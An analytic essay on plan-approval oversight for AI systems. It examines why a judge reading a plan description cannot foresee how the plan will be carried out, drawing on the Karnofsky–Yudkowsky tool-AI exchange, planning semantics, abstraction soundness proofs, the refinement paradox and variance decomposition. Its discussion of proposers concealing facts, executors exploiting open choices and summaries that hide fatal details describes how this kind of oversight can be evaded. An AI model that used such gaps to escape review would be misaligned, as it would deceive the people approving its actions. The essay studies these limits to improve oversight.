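# The gap between an approved plan description and how the plan is carried out

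## What does a judge approve when it approves a plan?

People often judge a plan before anyone carries it out, usually by reading a description of it. A town council votes on a public works proposal, and an ethics committee approves or rejects a clinical trial based on its protocol. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, have proposed the same check for AI systems. The system writes out what it would do and acts only after a person or a second AI system has read and approved the text. This appeals mainly because little is lost if a plan is refused at that point. But the consequences depend on how the plan is carried out, and no description short enough to read can specify all of that.

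First, a *proposer*, either a person or an AI system, writes a *plan description*. A *judge* then reads the description, rates it, and approves or rejects it. The judge can be a person or a language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text. Finally, an *executor* acts, and its actions have consequences. The proposer and executor can be the same. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands or sending emails, often writes a plan and then carries it out itself.

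Suppose a town engineer proposes to replace all the lead water pipes in the eastern district with copper, from the street main to the kitchen tap, before the end of the year. The council reads only that sentence and approves it. The sentence doesn't specify which street comes first or whether the crews flush the lines afterward. Flushing matters a good deal because work on old lead pipes shakes particles loose. Each of these is an *open choice*, a decision that the plan description leaves to the executor. All the ways of replacing the pipes that fit the sentence are its *permitted executions*. The council probably pictured a careful one, but it approved all of them, including any that end badly.

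If the engineer adds that crews must flush every line for half an hour, the new text is a *refinement*, which permits only some of the executions the earlier text permitted. A crew that lays copper only as far as the garden wall and leaves the last ten metres of lead in the ground has made a *departure*, an action by the executor that contradicts the plan description.

### Whose approval?

A judge needs a standard for evaluating a plan description. One standard is the council's own opinion, but the councillors may never have heard of loose lead particles, and they may have voted late in the evening. An appealing alternative is *idealized approval*, the approval people would give if they were better informed and had reflected longer.

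The best-known ancestor of this idea is an objective that Yudkowsky (2004) proposed for a very advanced AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* words it, the AI would predict what an idealized version of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and would look for the wishes that converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later list of conditions, in which the imagined people know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly. Idealized approval of a plan is much less demanding, because it only requires working out whether such people would approve that plan, rather than everything they would want.

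Still, nobody can poll them, since they do not exist. Someone or something has to predict their answer, and a language model has at least absorbed much of what people have written about their values. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued for using a model in roughly this way. He read MIRI's writers as having long held that two things would be hard: writing down a function that gives the value of any outcome, and getting an AI to care about that function. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had made considerable progress on the first problem, but he made no claim about the second. In his view, it could tell people in plain text whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an average person could. He argued that people could soon ask a successor the same question and use its replies as an adequate "human value function".

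Barnett's standard was the ordinary person's judgement. In a footnote, he treats extrapolated volition as something to hope for in an ideal world, not as the minimum humanity needs to survive. Predicting idealized approval is therefore harder than the task Barnett gave the model, and the predictions are harder to check. Researchers can compare a model's answers with a survey of average people, but they cannot survey people who have reflected for longer than anyone has.

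Applying Barnett's argument to plans raises a more basic difficulty, because his function rates outcomes. In the ideal version, described in an Arbital passage he quotes, the function would take in a complete physical description of the universe and return its value. A judge of plans gets only a paragraph, so it has to guess what the plan would lead to before it can rate the outcome.

A comment on Barnett's post raises a similar problem. It describes a loop in which a planner generates a plan and waits, a human or a language model reads it, and the system enacts the plan if the answer is yes. But the planner works in some internal format, which must be translated into English before anyone can judge the plan. The commenter noted that two different plans can have the same description in natural language, and that choosing what to mention depends on values and background assumptions the translator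 may not have. The commenter had ideas for resolving both problems, given a good enough translator.

That seems right about the choice of what to mention but too hopeful about the shared description. A better translator picks better details, but if two plans differ only in something the text omits, no judge can tell them apart by reading it, however wise the judge is. According to the same comment, a human could judge as well as the model, only more slowly. A designer can also specify the model exactly, as a component of the system, but neither this nor its speed restores the missing detail.

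Idealizing the judges may not supply the missing details of execution, because "better informed" could mean two things. If the idealized people know what the executor is going to do, they are approving an execution, and a model that predicts their answer from the text must forecast every open choice that matters. If they know more about the world in general but have the same paragraph in front of them, they will sometimes approve paragraphs that end badly. Longer reflection can improve the values and general knowledge that people bring to a text, but it cannot reveal details of the execution such as whether the crew will flush the pipes.

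### The tool AI exchange

The loop in that comment is older than current language models, and the commenter compared it to a proposal from 2012. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. His *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

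Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating the action A that would maximize some parameter P, given the data. The agent then executes A, while the tool gives the user a readable summary of the calculation, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and what other actions score well. The tool's instructions don't tell it to maximize anything through its display, so he saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive. He also thought most software already worked this way.

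An earlier version shows more clearly how the idea works. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), an email debate with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute, Karnofsky wrote his idea as a few lines of pseudocode. The program builds a scoring function from what the user says he wants. For every possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data and scores it, then keeps the action with the highest score. The last line is `report($leading_action)`, which breaks the action into component parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions.

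When asked which part of the program worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function. He had also warned that users' questions could be ambiguous. Karnofsky thought this warning applied much less to a program that only reports than to one built to bring about an outcome, because the user can look at the instructions and add constraints. But the program scores the action, in whatever detail it represents it, while the user sees only the report. The text he approves is therefore different from the action the program scored highest, and he can add constraints only about features he has seen in the report.

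Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what a tool would produce if asked to prevent human suffering. A really effective plan, he wrote, would tell someone to implement an algorithm, fund a certain laboratory or email a certain politician, or more likely would be a long sequence of commands to type. It would not be a list of options like "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", from which a person could simply pick the cure. Nobody can judge the plan's value from such instructions, so everyone depends on the summary. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarize was nearly the whole problem.

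He then tried, with little success, to say what makes a summary good. If a good summary is one that people in the future would agree was good, then a plan to kill everyone, labeled "cure all humans", might score highest, depending on how the designers define agreement. People also cannot teach the program by comparing summaries and picking the better ones, because they do not know what the summaries describe, though he granted that they could make spot checks.

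Some readers answered that Armstrong was assuming an opaque program, while Karnofsky had a transparent one in mind. This is a fair reply to Armstrong's point about trickery, but a much weaker one to his point about length. Someone with access to all of a million commands still needs a summary, and even an honest summary leaves out nearly all of them. A joke in the comments under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the critique, gives an extreme example. The user asks the tool for peace on earth, the full report reads "press Enter for achieving peace", and the joke ends with silence two years later. A judge who saw only that report would find it hard to disapprove of the plan.

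Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky on behalf of the institute that same year. He listed four components of the proposed program that nobody had explained how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds plans, and one that explains a plan to the user. He stressed that the last of these, reporting the leading action to the user, is not trivial. A chess computer such as Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the basis for that move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify even that the protein folds as predicted.

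Requiring that plans be understandable can still lead to bad outcomes, as an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader shows. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program answers that he will soon die of it and that nothing can prevent this. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The example assumes a program that chooses explanations by how accurate the user's resulting beliefs will be. A program that chooses them by how good the result will be has the opposite fault, since a false explanation may be what gets the user to act well. Yudkowsky added that he had thought seriously about what exactly people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

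Armstrong found one real advantage in the tool, which depends on humans carrying out the plan themselves. Suppose a plan begins with killing one named person, then another, then another. An agent could work down the list, but humans carrying out the steps would grow suspicious after two and stop. Armstrong also used this point against the tool, because a program that searches for effective plans would then favour plans that people cannot stop, or would not want to stop until too late. A driver who accepts a route from Google Maps also drives it, and so keeps judging it at every junction. When a separate executor carries out the plan, the judge may have no further part after approving it.

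People do tend to hand execution over to software. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator wrote that he habitually builds a program to answer a question and, once it answers reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He said that long experience and many errors had taught him to do this without making a mess, but that he still got surprises.

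In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the case in which the same AI proposes a plan and carries it out. He distinguished oracles, which only answer questions, from genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and from sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own. He suggested that a genie or a sovereign could offer a preview, describing what it will do before it does it. Since the system would be describing its own actions, it would at least be in a position to predict what will follow.

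In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), written for her online reading group on the book, Katja Grace doubts how much the preview would help. The future is large and complicated compared with a human brain or a short conversation, so the genie has to summarize heavily. If the genie broadly understands human values, whatever would spoil the result is probably a subtle detail, which people will notice only if the genie points it out. The preview therefore helps when the genie knows that some feature of its plan might bother people but is unsure whether it would. A genie that is wrong about their values, and does not know how it is wrong, will leave out the fatal detail in good faith. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a similar limit on another advantage of genies. They can question the user before and during a task, but only if they first recognize that the situation is ambiguous. The judge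 therefore cannot review a choice that the executor makes without noticing.

### Four sources of error

Much of the 2012 exchange was about a powerful program whose report might mislead its users. The pipes in the eastern district can go wrong in four ways even without such a program.

The crews may reconnect the houses without flushing the lines, so that families drink loosened lead for weeks. Because the description did not mention flushing, this is an error from an open choice. The crews may also stop at the garden wall, which is a departure from the plan. Or they may do everything as the council pictured it, including flushing, but the copper corrodes because the local water is acidic and nobody thought of that. In this case, the council understood what the crews would do but wrongly predicted the result. Finally, the engineer may know that the copper comes from a batch that failed inspection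 and leave this out so that the council will vote yes, which is deliberate concealment.

Barnett makes a related distinction between instructions that fail to capture what someone intends and a person who does not want to obey them. Open choices in a plan are a case of incomplete instructions. Departures from the plan include more than disobedience, because a willing crew can also misread the plan or run out of pipe.

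A little notation keeps the errors apart. Let J(d) be the value that the judge assigns to description d, and V(e) the value of e, the execution that takes place. The *execution gap* is the difference between them, J(d) − V(e). Now let p be the execution that the judge pictured while reading. Then

J(d) − V(e) = [J(d) − V(p)] + [V(p) − V(e)].

The part J(d) − V(p) is the judge's error about the value of the actions it pictured. If the judge weighs results as it should, this is a forecasting error. The part V(p) − V(e) arises when the executor does something other than what the judge pictured. If e is one of the permitted executions of d, the difference is due to open choices; otherwise, it is due to a departure. Suppose the council rates the pipe plan at 80 points out of 100. The careful job it pictured would have been worth 70, because of some corrosion, and the unflushed job the crews did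 was worth 30. The execution gap is 50 points, of which 10 are forecasting error and 40 come from an open choice. If a judge considers several possible executions, their average value can replace V(p). Concealment has no term of its own, because a dishonest proposer either gets the judge to picture the wrong actions or gets it to expect too much of the right ones.

The subject here is open choices and departures, both of which arise even when the proposer is honest and the judge forecasts well.

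The *visible share* is the fraction of the variation in results across many plans that differences between their descriptions account for. The rest of the variation occurs among executions of the same description. In symbols, the visible share is Var(E[V | d]) / Var(V), the variance of the average result for each description divided by the variance of all results. It would be 1 if everyone who received the same text achieved the same result, and 0 if every text led to the same result on average, in which case reading the texts would not help in choosing between the plans. A judge that has only the text cannot account for more of the variation than this share, whatever its values and however long it reflects.

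## How can one description cover both good and bad results?

Suppose a hospital manager proposes to cut the waiting list by a fifth with existing staff. Call this plan D. The plan is clear, and anyone can check afterwards whether the hospital did it. But the hospital could do it in very different ways. Doctors could run extra clinics. Clerks could reorder the list by urgency and, in the process, find people who no longer need an appointment. The office could phone everyone and remove any patient who misses the call. Or the manager could move doctors and nurses from emergency care.

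All four shorten the list by a fifth without adding anyone to the payroll, so they are all permitted executions of D. Suppose the judge, fully informed, would value them at +10, +6, −8 and −20, where 0 means leaving the hospital as it is. These numbers are invented, and a real plan has far more than four permitted executions. A rival plan, E, is to send every patient a reminder before an appointment. Its permitted executions differ only in wording and timing, and are worth +2, +1, 0 and −1.

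For the purpose of judging, a plan description is the set of ways the plan could be carried out, each with its own value. To give the plan a single score, a judge has to combine these values into one number, and the choice of method determines which plan scores highest.

| | Plan D | Plan E | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best permitted execution | +10 | +2 | D |
| Average | −3 | +0.5 | E |
| Worst permitted execution | −20 | −1 | E |

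Each row fits a different executor. A medical director who shares the judge's aims and knows the hospital will run the extra clinics, so the first row fits her. If chance makes the four executions equally likely, the judge should use the average. The bottom row gives the lowest value to expect from executors with other aims, who need not be hostile. A manager whose bonus depends on the length of the list, and who dislikes paying overtime, will probably strike off the patients who miss a call, which gives −8. He could reach −20 just by caring about the list and not about the emergency department.

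Whether D is better than E depends on how far the executor can be trusted. Let q be the probability that the executor picks the best permitted execution. If it otherwise picks at random, D is worth 10q − 3(1 − q) and E is worth 2q + 0.5(1 − q), so D is worth more once q exceeds about 0.30. If it otherwise picks the worst execution, q must exceed about 0.70. A judge could therefore reasonably approve D at one hospital and refuse the same description at another where q is lower.

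Idealized approval depends on the executor in the same way. Two groups with the same values and the same knowledge of medicine could disagree about plan D because they pictured different managers running it. If a language model bases an answer of +10 only on the extra clinics, that answer assumes the medical director will run the plan.

### Judging a plan by its best execution

AI planning research has dealt with incomplete plans for decades, because no program can plan a long task one tiny movement at a time. In his lecture *Life* (2012), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calculated that sending ten commands a second to each of 640 muscles for a hundred years makes about 20 trillion actions in a human life. People cope by deciding on large actions first and settling the steps later. A planning program can do the same. It starts with *high-level actions*, such as "go to the airport",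 and refines them into smaller ones, such as "walk to the station" and "take the train", until it has only *primitive actions*, which the machine can carry out directly.

*Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley thesis, examines how a program can tell whether a high-level plan works without first looking at its low-level versions. Planning researchers had long hoped for the *downward refinement property*, which holds if every high-level plan that appears to succeed has at least one sequence of primitive actions that does succeed. With this property, a program can commit to a high-level plan and never have to revise it. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, called it a strong requirement that practical problems do not often meet. They instead worked out how much a program must search when a high-level plan has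 only some probability of being workable.

In 2007, Russell, Bhaskara Marthi and Jason Wolfe proved that the downward refinement property always holds if a program's assertions about its high-level actions are true. But it is hard to make a true assertion about an action that can end in several ways. Going to the airport, for example, leaves a car there if the traveller drives but not if they take the train.

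Marthi, Russell and Wolfe describe a high-level action by its *reachable set*, which contains every state the action could end in. "Go to the airport" always puts the traveller at the airport and may also put her car there. In a plan with several steps, the program starts the second step from every state in which the first could end, and so on. If the final set contains a state in which the goal holds, the plan counts as a solution, since some way of filling in the details reaches that state. They call this rule for what a plan description means an *angelic* semantics. Russell explained that the rule is right for their programs because the agent itself, rather than an adversary or nature, will settle whatever is uncertain.

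Reachable sets can be too complicated to write down exactly, so the program approximates each one with two sets. The larger set includes every reachable state, and the smaller set includes only reachable states. The plan can succeed if the smaller set contains a goal state, and it cannot succeed if the larger set contains none. If only the larger set contains a goal state, the program has to refine the plan to determine whether it can succeed. These descriptions can save time. On one simulated warehouse problem that required a 90-step plan, planners without them had not finished after 10,000 seconds.

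*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) applies the angelic rule to costs. In its example, a robot has to cross a building whose doors open only when it presses the right switches. An abstract plan, such as "stay in region 2 until you enter region 3", is defined as a set of paths, and its cost is that of the lowest-cost path in the set. A refinement is a subset of those paths. Its lowest-cost path is also in the original set, so a refinement can never have a lower cost than the plan it came from.

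Let P be the set of executions a description permits, and let V(e) be the value of an execution e. The description's angelic value is max V(e) over P, and its worst-case value is min V(e) over P. Removing executions from P can't raise the maximum or lower the minimum, but it can move the average either way. So under the angelic rule, making a plan vaguer never lowers its score, and a plan to do anything at all scores as high as the best action available to anyone. Vega-Brown and Roy's search starts from such a plan, a single operator named Act, and narrows it down. This is harmless in their program, which keeps refining the plan until it has a path the robot can follow. A judge who applied the same rule to a paragraph without refining it this way would rate the vaguest proposals highest.

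Vega-Brown and Roy also compute an upper bound on each abstract plan's cost. The bound covers a bad starting position but assumes the robot takes its best path from there, so it does not protect against a bad execution.

People who write a specification for others to implement usually use the opposite convention, which computer scientists call *demonic*. The customer can't force any particular choice, so she must be ready to accept any result the specification allows, including the worst. The two conventions give similar values for plan E, +2 and −1, but their values for plan D differ by 30 points.

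A single plan can involve choices by both an agent and its environment. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) treats the agent's choices as angelic and calls the environment's choices devilish. In the paper's example, a driver has to get from one town to another, and a tyre may go flat on any stretch of road. The short route, which passes through one town with no spare tyres, is a *weak plan*, meaning that it reaches the goal if the environment cooperates. A detour through three towns that all have spares is a *strong plan*, which reaches the goal whatever happens to the tyres.

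The choice of road is angelic for the driver, who can pick one that ends well. A judge who approves the journey and goes home controls neither the road nor the tyres, so the approval is strong only if every permitted route ends well. I think most people would say that requiring this of every plan is too strict, since almost any English sentence permits something terrible. People also know more about a hospital manager than about a tyre. But the angelic reading depends on that kind of knowledge, which the plan description does not supply.

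### Sound abstractions

Anyone who does not choose how a plan is carried out would like a guarantee that covers every way it could be carried out. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives conditions under which a high-level plan has such a guarantee. The paper starts with two formal theories of the same agent, one coarse and one detailed, connected by a *refinement mapping*. The mapping translates each high-level action into a small program of low-level actions, which may leave choices open, and each high-level fact into a condition in low-level terms.

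One example is a courier who takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. In the high-level theory, he takes a route and delivers the shipment. In the low-level theory, he takes particular roads, some of which may be closed, then unloads the shipment and gets a signature. The high-level fact "delivered" translates as "unloaded and signed for".

The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* if every world that fits the low-level theory has a high-level counterpart that stays in step with it. Staying in step has two parts:

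- The two worlds agree, after translation, on every high-level fact.
- If a high-level action is possible in one, then its low-level program can run to completion in the other, and the reverse. After the action the two worlds are again in step.

Suppose that the high-level theory implies that the courier can carry out a sequence of actions α and that some condition φ will then hold. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that, if the abstraction is sound, the low-level theory implies that at least one execution of α is possible and makes the translation of φ true. So far this resembles the angelic guarantee. But they also prove that all the executions of α agree about φ. With P(α) for the completed executions of α,

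(some e in P(α) makes φ true) ⇒ (every e in P(α) makes φ true).

If the courier completes the plan, the café gets a shipment that someone has unloaded and signed for, whichever open roads he picks. He can also decide how to do each step when he reaches it, because no way of completing an early step blocks a later one. All of this holds even if he is bored and doesn't share the aims behind the plan.

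This may be all a judge needs for some plans, but φ has to be a condition that the high-level vocabulary can express. Suppose that the low-level theory also recorded whether the van blocks the exit of a fire station while the courier unloads. One way of delivering might block the exit and another might not. The abstraction could still be sound, because no high-level word translates into a blocked exit, and the theorem would not cover that difference.

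Plan D is described only in terms of the length of the waiting list and the number of staff, and its four executions agree on both. Someone could build a high-level theory around those two facts, prove it sound, and correctly conclude that every way of carrying out D cuts the list by a fifth with existing staff. The proof would also cover the execution that empties the emergency department. The difference between +10 and −20 comes from facts that these terms can't express.

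The hospital could add the missing term, "emergency waiting time", to the high-level vocabulary. The four executions would then no longer agree on every high-level fact, so the abstraction would stop being sound. The manager would have to break "cut the list" into separate actions, each with a definite effect on emergency care. The failed proof would have prompted this improvement, but only after somebody had thought of emergency care.

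Automation does not remove the need to choose the high-level words first. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) describes a method that, for a restricted class of problems, computes a high-level theory from a low-level one, including what each action requires and changes. The method takes as input a refinement mapping, which already fixes the high-level words.

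The vocabulary also limits what a judge can learn later. Banihashemi and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, any low-level sequence of actions matches just one high-level sequence, so a program can watch an agent and report to a client or manager in high-level terms. A report in plan D's terms would be the same for the extra clinics and the emptied emergency department.

A description can also fail by permitting no executions. In the courier example, the high-level theory does not specify whether the shipment is priority, so it leaves open a route that priority shipments may not take. In the low-level theory, the shipment is express and cannot take that route. A soundness proof doesn't prevent this, because it covers what the high-level theory implies, and the theory only failed to rule the route out. Vega-Brown and Roy also remark that it is easy to write an abstract plan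 that contains no path. If a judge approves such a plan, no one can carry it out, and whatever the executor does next will depart from it.

Banihashemi and colleagues also prove an existence result for environments that can interfere. If the driver has a strong plan at the high level and can always complete its actions at the low level, then at least one low-level way of following the plan is also strong, but the driver still has to find it.

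### The refinement paradox

In all the examples so far, a judge with unlimited patience could check the permitted executions one by one and mark the bad ones. Some faults cannot be found this way. Computer security researchers encountered such faults when they tried to turn secure specifications into working programs.

Programmers often turn a specification into a program in steps, each of which makes the specification more concrete. A step is correct if the new version permits only behaviours that the old one permitted, which is also how a refinement relates to its plan description. The *refinement paradox* is that a correct step can reveal a secret that the earlier version kept hidden. Suppose a system holds a secret bit and its specification is "output any bit". This reveals nothing about the secret, because an observer may see a 0 or a 1 whatever the secret is. But "output the secret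 bit" is a correct refinement, since it always outputs a bit, and the resulting program prints the secret every time it runs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a version in which the system outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and explain what goes wrong. Some requirements, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", apply to each execution separately, so a reviewer can check any single run against them. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a *trace property*, where a trace is the record of one execution. If every execution in a set satisfies a trace property, then every execution in any subset does too, so refinement preserves the property.

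Secrecy, however, cannot be judged from a single run. Suppose the secret is 1 and the system prints 1. This run is harmless if the system could equally have printed 0, but it is a leak if the system would always have printed 1. Secrecy is therefore a requirement on the whole set of possible runs, called a *hyperproperty*, and removing runs can break it.

Another of their examples is much closer to everyday planning. A company promises that the mean response time of its service, over all executions, will be at most one second. The company can keep this promise even if a few executions are very slow. But removing the fast executions leaves a refinement whose mean response time is more than one second.

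The same is true of a plan's average value. Plan E averages 0.5, but an executor who always sends the reminders in the worst permitted way gets −1 while still following the plan. According to Clarkson and Schneider, the requirements that survive refinement are those that, whenever they hold for a set, also hold for every subset of it. "Every permitted execution is worth at least −1" meets this condition, but "the average is at least 0.5" and "at least one execution is worth +2" do not. Only the bottom row of the hospital table gives a number that a judge can still rely on after someone else has filled in the details.

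The paradox can arise without a computer. If the hospital's ethics committee approves the sentence "clinics may call patients in any order", a clinic that always calls the wealthiest first complies with it. The committee could not have prevented this by banning particular orders, because each order is acceptable on its own. A fair shuffle could produce any of them, including wealthiest first. The committee presumably wanted the order to be unrelated to wealth, which is a requirement on how the clinics choose across many days. A judge who imagines one good day, or even every possible day separately, will therefore not find the fault.

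The executor also doesn't have to be devious. A programmer who needs "any bit" might return whatever is already in the computer's memory, and that might be the secret.

Researchers have long known about this problem and have partial remedies. One is to impose a stricter requirement from the start. *Observational determinism*, as Clarkson and Schneider discuss it, requires that two runs which look the same to an ordinary user at the beginning continue to look the same. Refinement preserves this property. However, "output any bit" fails the requirement because the user may see either bit, so the designer has to give up the open choice. Clarkson and Schneider point out that such freedom can be useful, for example in letting a scheduler decide which task runs next. Other researchers have found special methods of refinement that preserve particular secrecy requirements. The general problem remained,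 and Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* took it as its starting point. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still calls the refinement of information-flow security an old and difficult task, while applying one of the known solutions.

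## How much of a plan's impact can be read from its text?

Plan D, the proposal to cut a hospital's waiting list by a fifth, can be carried out in ways worth anywhere from +10 to −20. For Plan E, the appointment reminders, the range is +2 to −1. A judge who has read both texts can tell the plans apart but does not know how either will be carried out. The visible share measures how much reading the text helps the judge predict a plan's impact.

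The calculation rests on the *law of total variance*. For an execution with value V and description d,

Var(V) = Var(E[V | d]) + E[Var(V | d)].

Here E[...] means an average, not plan E. Var(E[V | d]), the between-plan variance, is the numerator of the visible share. E[Var(V | d)], the within-plan variance, measures how much executions of the same description differ, averaged over the plans. The law holds because any result's distance from the overall average is the sum of its distance from its plan's average and that plan average's distance from the overall average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which cancels because the distances from a plan's own average add up to zero.

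Suppose that hospitals adopt D and E equally often and that each plan's four executions are equally likely.

| | Plan D | Plan E |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | −3 | +0.5 |
| Variance among its executions | 141 | 1.25 |

The overall average is −1.25. Each plan's average lies 1.75 points from it, so the between-plan variance is 1.75², or about 3.06. The within-plan variance is the average of 141 and 1.25, or about 71.1. The share of the variance visible in the plan's text is therefore 3.06 / (3.06 + 71.1), or about 4%. The other 96% arises after the judge reads the plan.

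Reading the plans is still worthwhile, since a judge who picks E over D gains 3.5 points on average. But if one hospital carries out D and another carries out E, the hospital with D does better half the time, because two of D's four executions beat everything E permits. Reading the plans therefore doesn't help the judge predict which of the two hospitals will do better.

### Why the share varies

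The 4% applies only to these two plans and this way of settling the open choices. If the medical director ran every hospital and always chose the best permitted execution, D would always be worth 10 and E always 2, so the share would be 100%.

The visible share also depends on which plans reach the judge. Suppose a third plan, as common as D and E, is to demolish the hospital, which is worth −200 however anyone does it. The visible share rises to more than 99%, although the judge is no better at choosing between D and E. So a judge might be very good at rejecting terrible proposals and nearly useless at choosing among the rest. If staff remove the terrible proposals before a committee meets, the visible share will usually be lower for the committee than it was for the staff.

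Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured something similar for AI agents. They had agents attempt the same questions up to 64 times each and calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. The formula is the same as for the visible share, with a question in place of a plan description. On the hardest level of GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, the intraclass correlation was 0.30 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.63 for its successor GPT-5, both with web search. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, it was 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-5.

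An agent can have a low figure without being erratic. GPT-4o's was low mainly because it answered only 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions correctly, so its success rate could hardly differ from one question to the next. Judging by the published numbers, its attempts at a given question varied less than GPT-5's.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) held much more than a text constant. They gave agents scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, and ran each of 432 configurations five times per task. A configuration specified the information the agent received, its language model, its time limit, how it reasoned, and how firmly the prompt told it to check its work. Differences between configurations accounted for 46% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts and 39% among all completed runs, so even the whole configuration left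 more than half of the variation unexplained. Both experiments scored answers rather than a plan's value to anyone, so they can't be used to estimate how much of a plan's impact is typically visible in its text, but they make it hard to believe that a typical share exists.

Human experts also produce different results from the same text. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. All the teams had the same survey data, yet they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the data included two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas from pensions to housing. His objection is a reason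 to doubt that social science is as unreliable as the study suggests. But it also means that a hypothesis that looked precise had left open what to measure, which is a problem for anyone judging a plan from its text.

Sometimes most of a plan's impact depends on one choice it leaves open. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 AI agents that independently tested six hypotheses about the same stock-market data. For some hypotheses, a single choice of method accounted for nearly all the variance between agents, and agents that made the same choice differed little in how they carried it out. A judge would have to know which choice that was, and it may not be on any list prepared in advance. In an earlier experiment that *ForkSCOPE* (2026) recounts, researchers recovered 1,120 items from AI analysts' work, and about a third were not on the researchers' prepared list of choices. At least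 one unlisted decision changed an analysis's conclusion.

### Why a cleverer judge does not help

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently intelligent judge could work out the rest. A result in information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, rules this out. It concerns *mutual information*, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let J be the judge's score, and suppose the judge knows nothing about this particular execution except what is in description d. Then

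I(V; J) ≤ I(V; d),

where I(V; J) is the mutual information between the value and the score. Whatever the judge does with the text, including thinking about it for a thousand years, the score cannot contain more information about the result than the text did.

The same limit applies to variance. The squared correlation between a judge's scores and the actual values can't exceed the visible share. In the hospital example, this caps the correlation at about 0.20. Intelligence still matters below the cap, because a poor judge may miss clues in the text, such as a mention of medical urgency that suggests a doctor will be in charge.

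A language model that predicts idealized approval from the text has the same cap, even if the idealized people would know what the executor will do.

The inequality's limit no longer applies once the judge has other information about how the plan will be carried out. Suppose the medical director, who always picks the best permitted execution, runs half the hospitals, and managers who pick at random run the other half. The descriptions account for only about 2% of the variation in results, however carefully a judge studies them. A judge who also knows who will be in charge can account for about 39%.

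### Knowing how such plans usually go

An experienced judge could object that a reader's background knowledge fills in much of what a plan's text omits. Someone who has watched fifty hospitals try to shorten their waiting lists knows roughly what such hospitals do, and a language model may have read about hundreds of them.

Experience with how plans are carried out helps a judge, but the visible share already accounts for it. E[V | d] averages over what executors do when they receive the text, so the calculation assumes a judge who knows exactly how often each execution happens. Experience can bring a judge closer to that limit but not past it, because a judge who knows what hospitals usually do with plan D still can't tell which of them is about to empty its emergency department.

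Suppose nine in ten hospitals that receive plan D run the extra clinics, and the tenth moves its emergency staff. The average value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so a judge who scores D at 7 is right about hospitals as a group. But if the plan goes to a new kind of executor that always moves the emergency staff because that is the cheapest way to shorten the list, the execution gap is 7 − (−20) = 27 points, no matter how much the judge has read about hospitals.

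Wiedmann and colleagues found an executor that would surprise an experienced judge. In one of their tasks, agents had to answer 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The agents' language models could answer about 97% of them unaided, while a specialist astronomy model they could consult scored only 67%, so the sensible course was to ignore the specialist. Wiedmann and colleagues report that 99.8% of runs used it anyway, including nearly all the runs in which nobody had mentioned it, and that the average score was about 69%. A judge who had watched these agents for an afternoon would have predicted this result almost exactly, but one who pictured a competent person doing the task would have expected the agents to try answering the questions themselves.

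Past experience can be very informative, provided it comes from the same kind of executor. A judge may not have such experience with a new AI system yet, and would then have to rely on experience with human executors or older systems.

### Choosing the plan with the highest score

So far the judge has only rated plans. In practice, someone usually compares the ratings of several plans and carries out the highest-rated one. Whether this widens the execution gap depends on how the judge handles open choices and on who wrote the descriptions.

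A judge who knows that chance settles the choices a plan leaves open, and who scores each plan at its true average, gives D −3 and E +0.5. The judge picks E and on average gets the expected 0.5. Adding a thousand more plans wouldn't introduce any bias, because if every score equals the average value of executing that text, so does the highest score. The chosen plan may still go badly, but it is as likely to do so as the judge expected.

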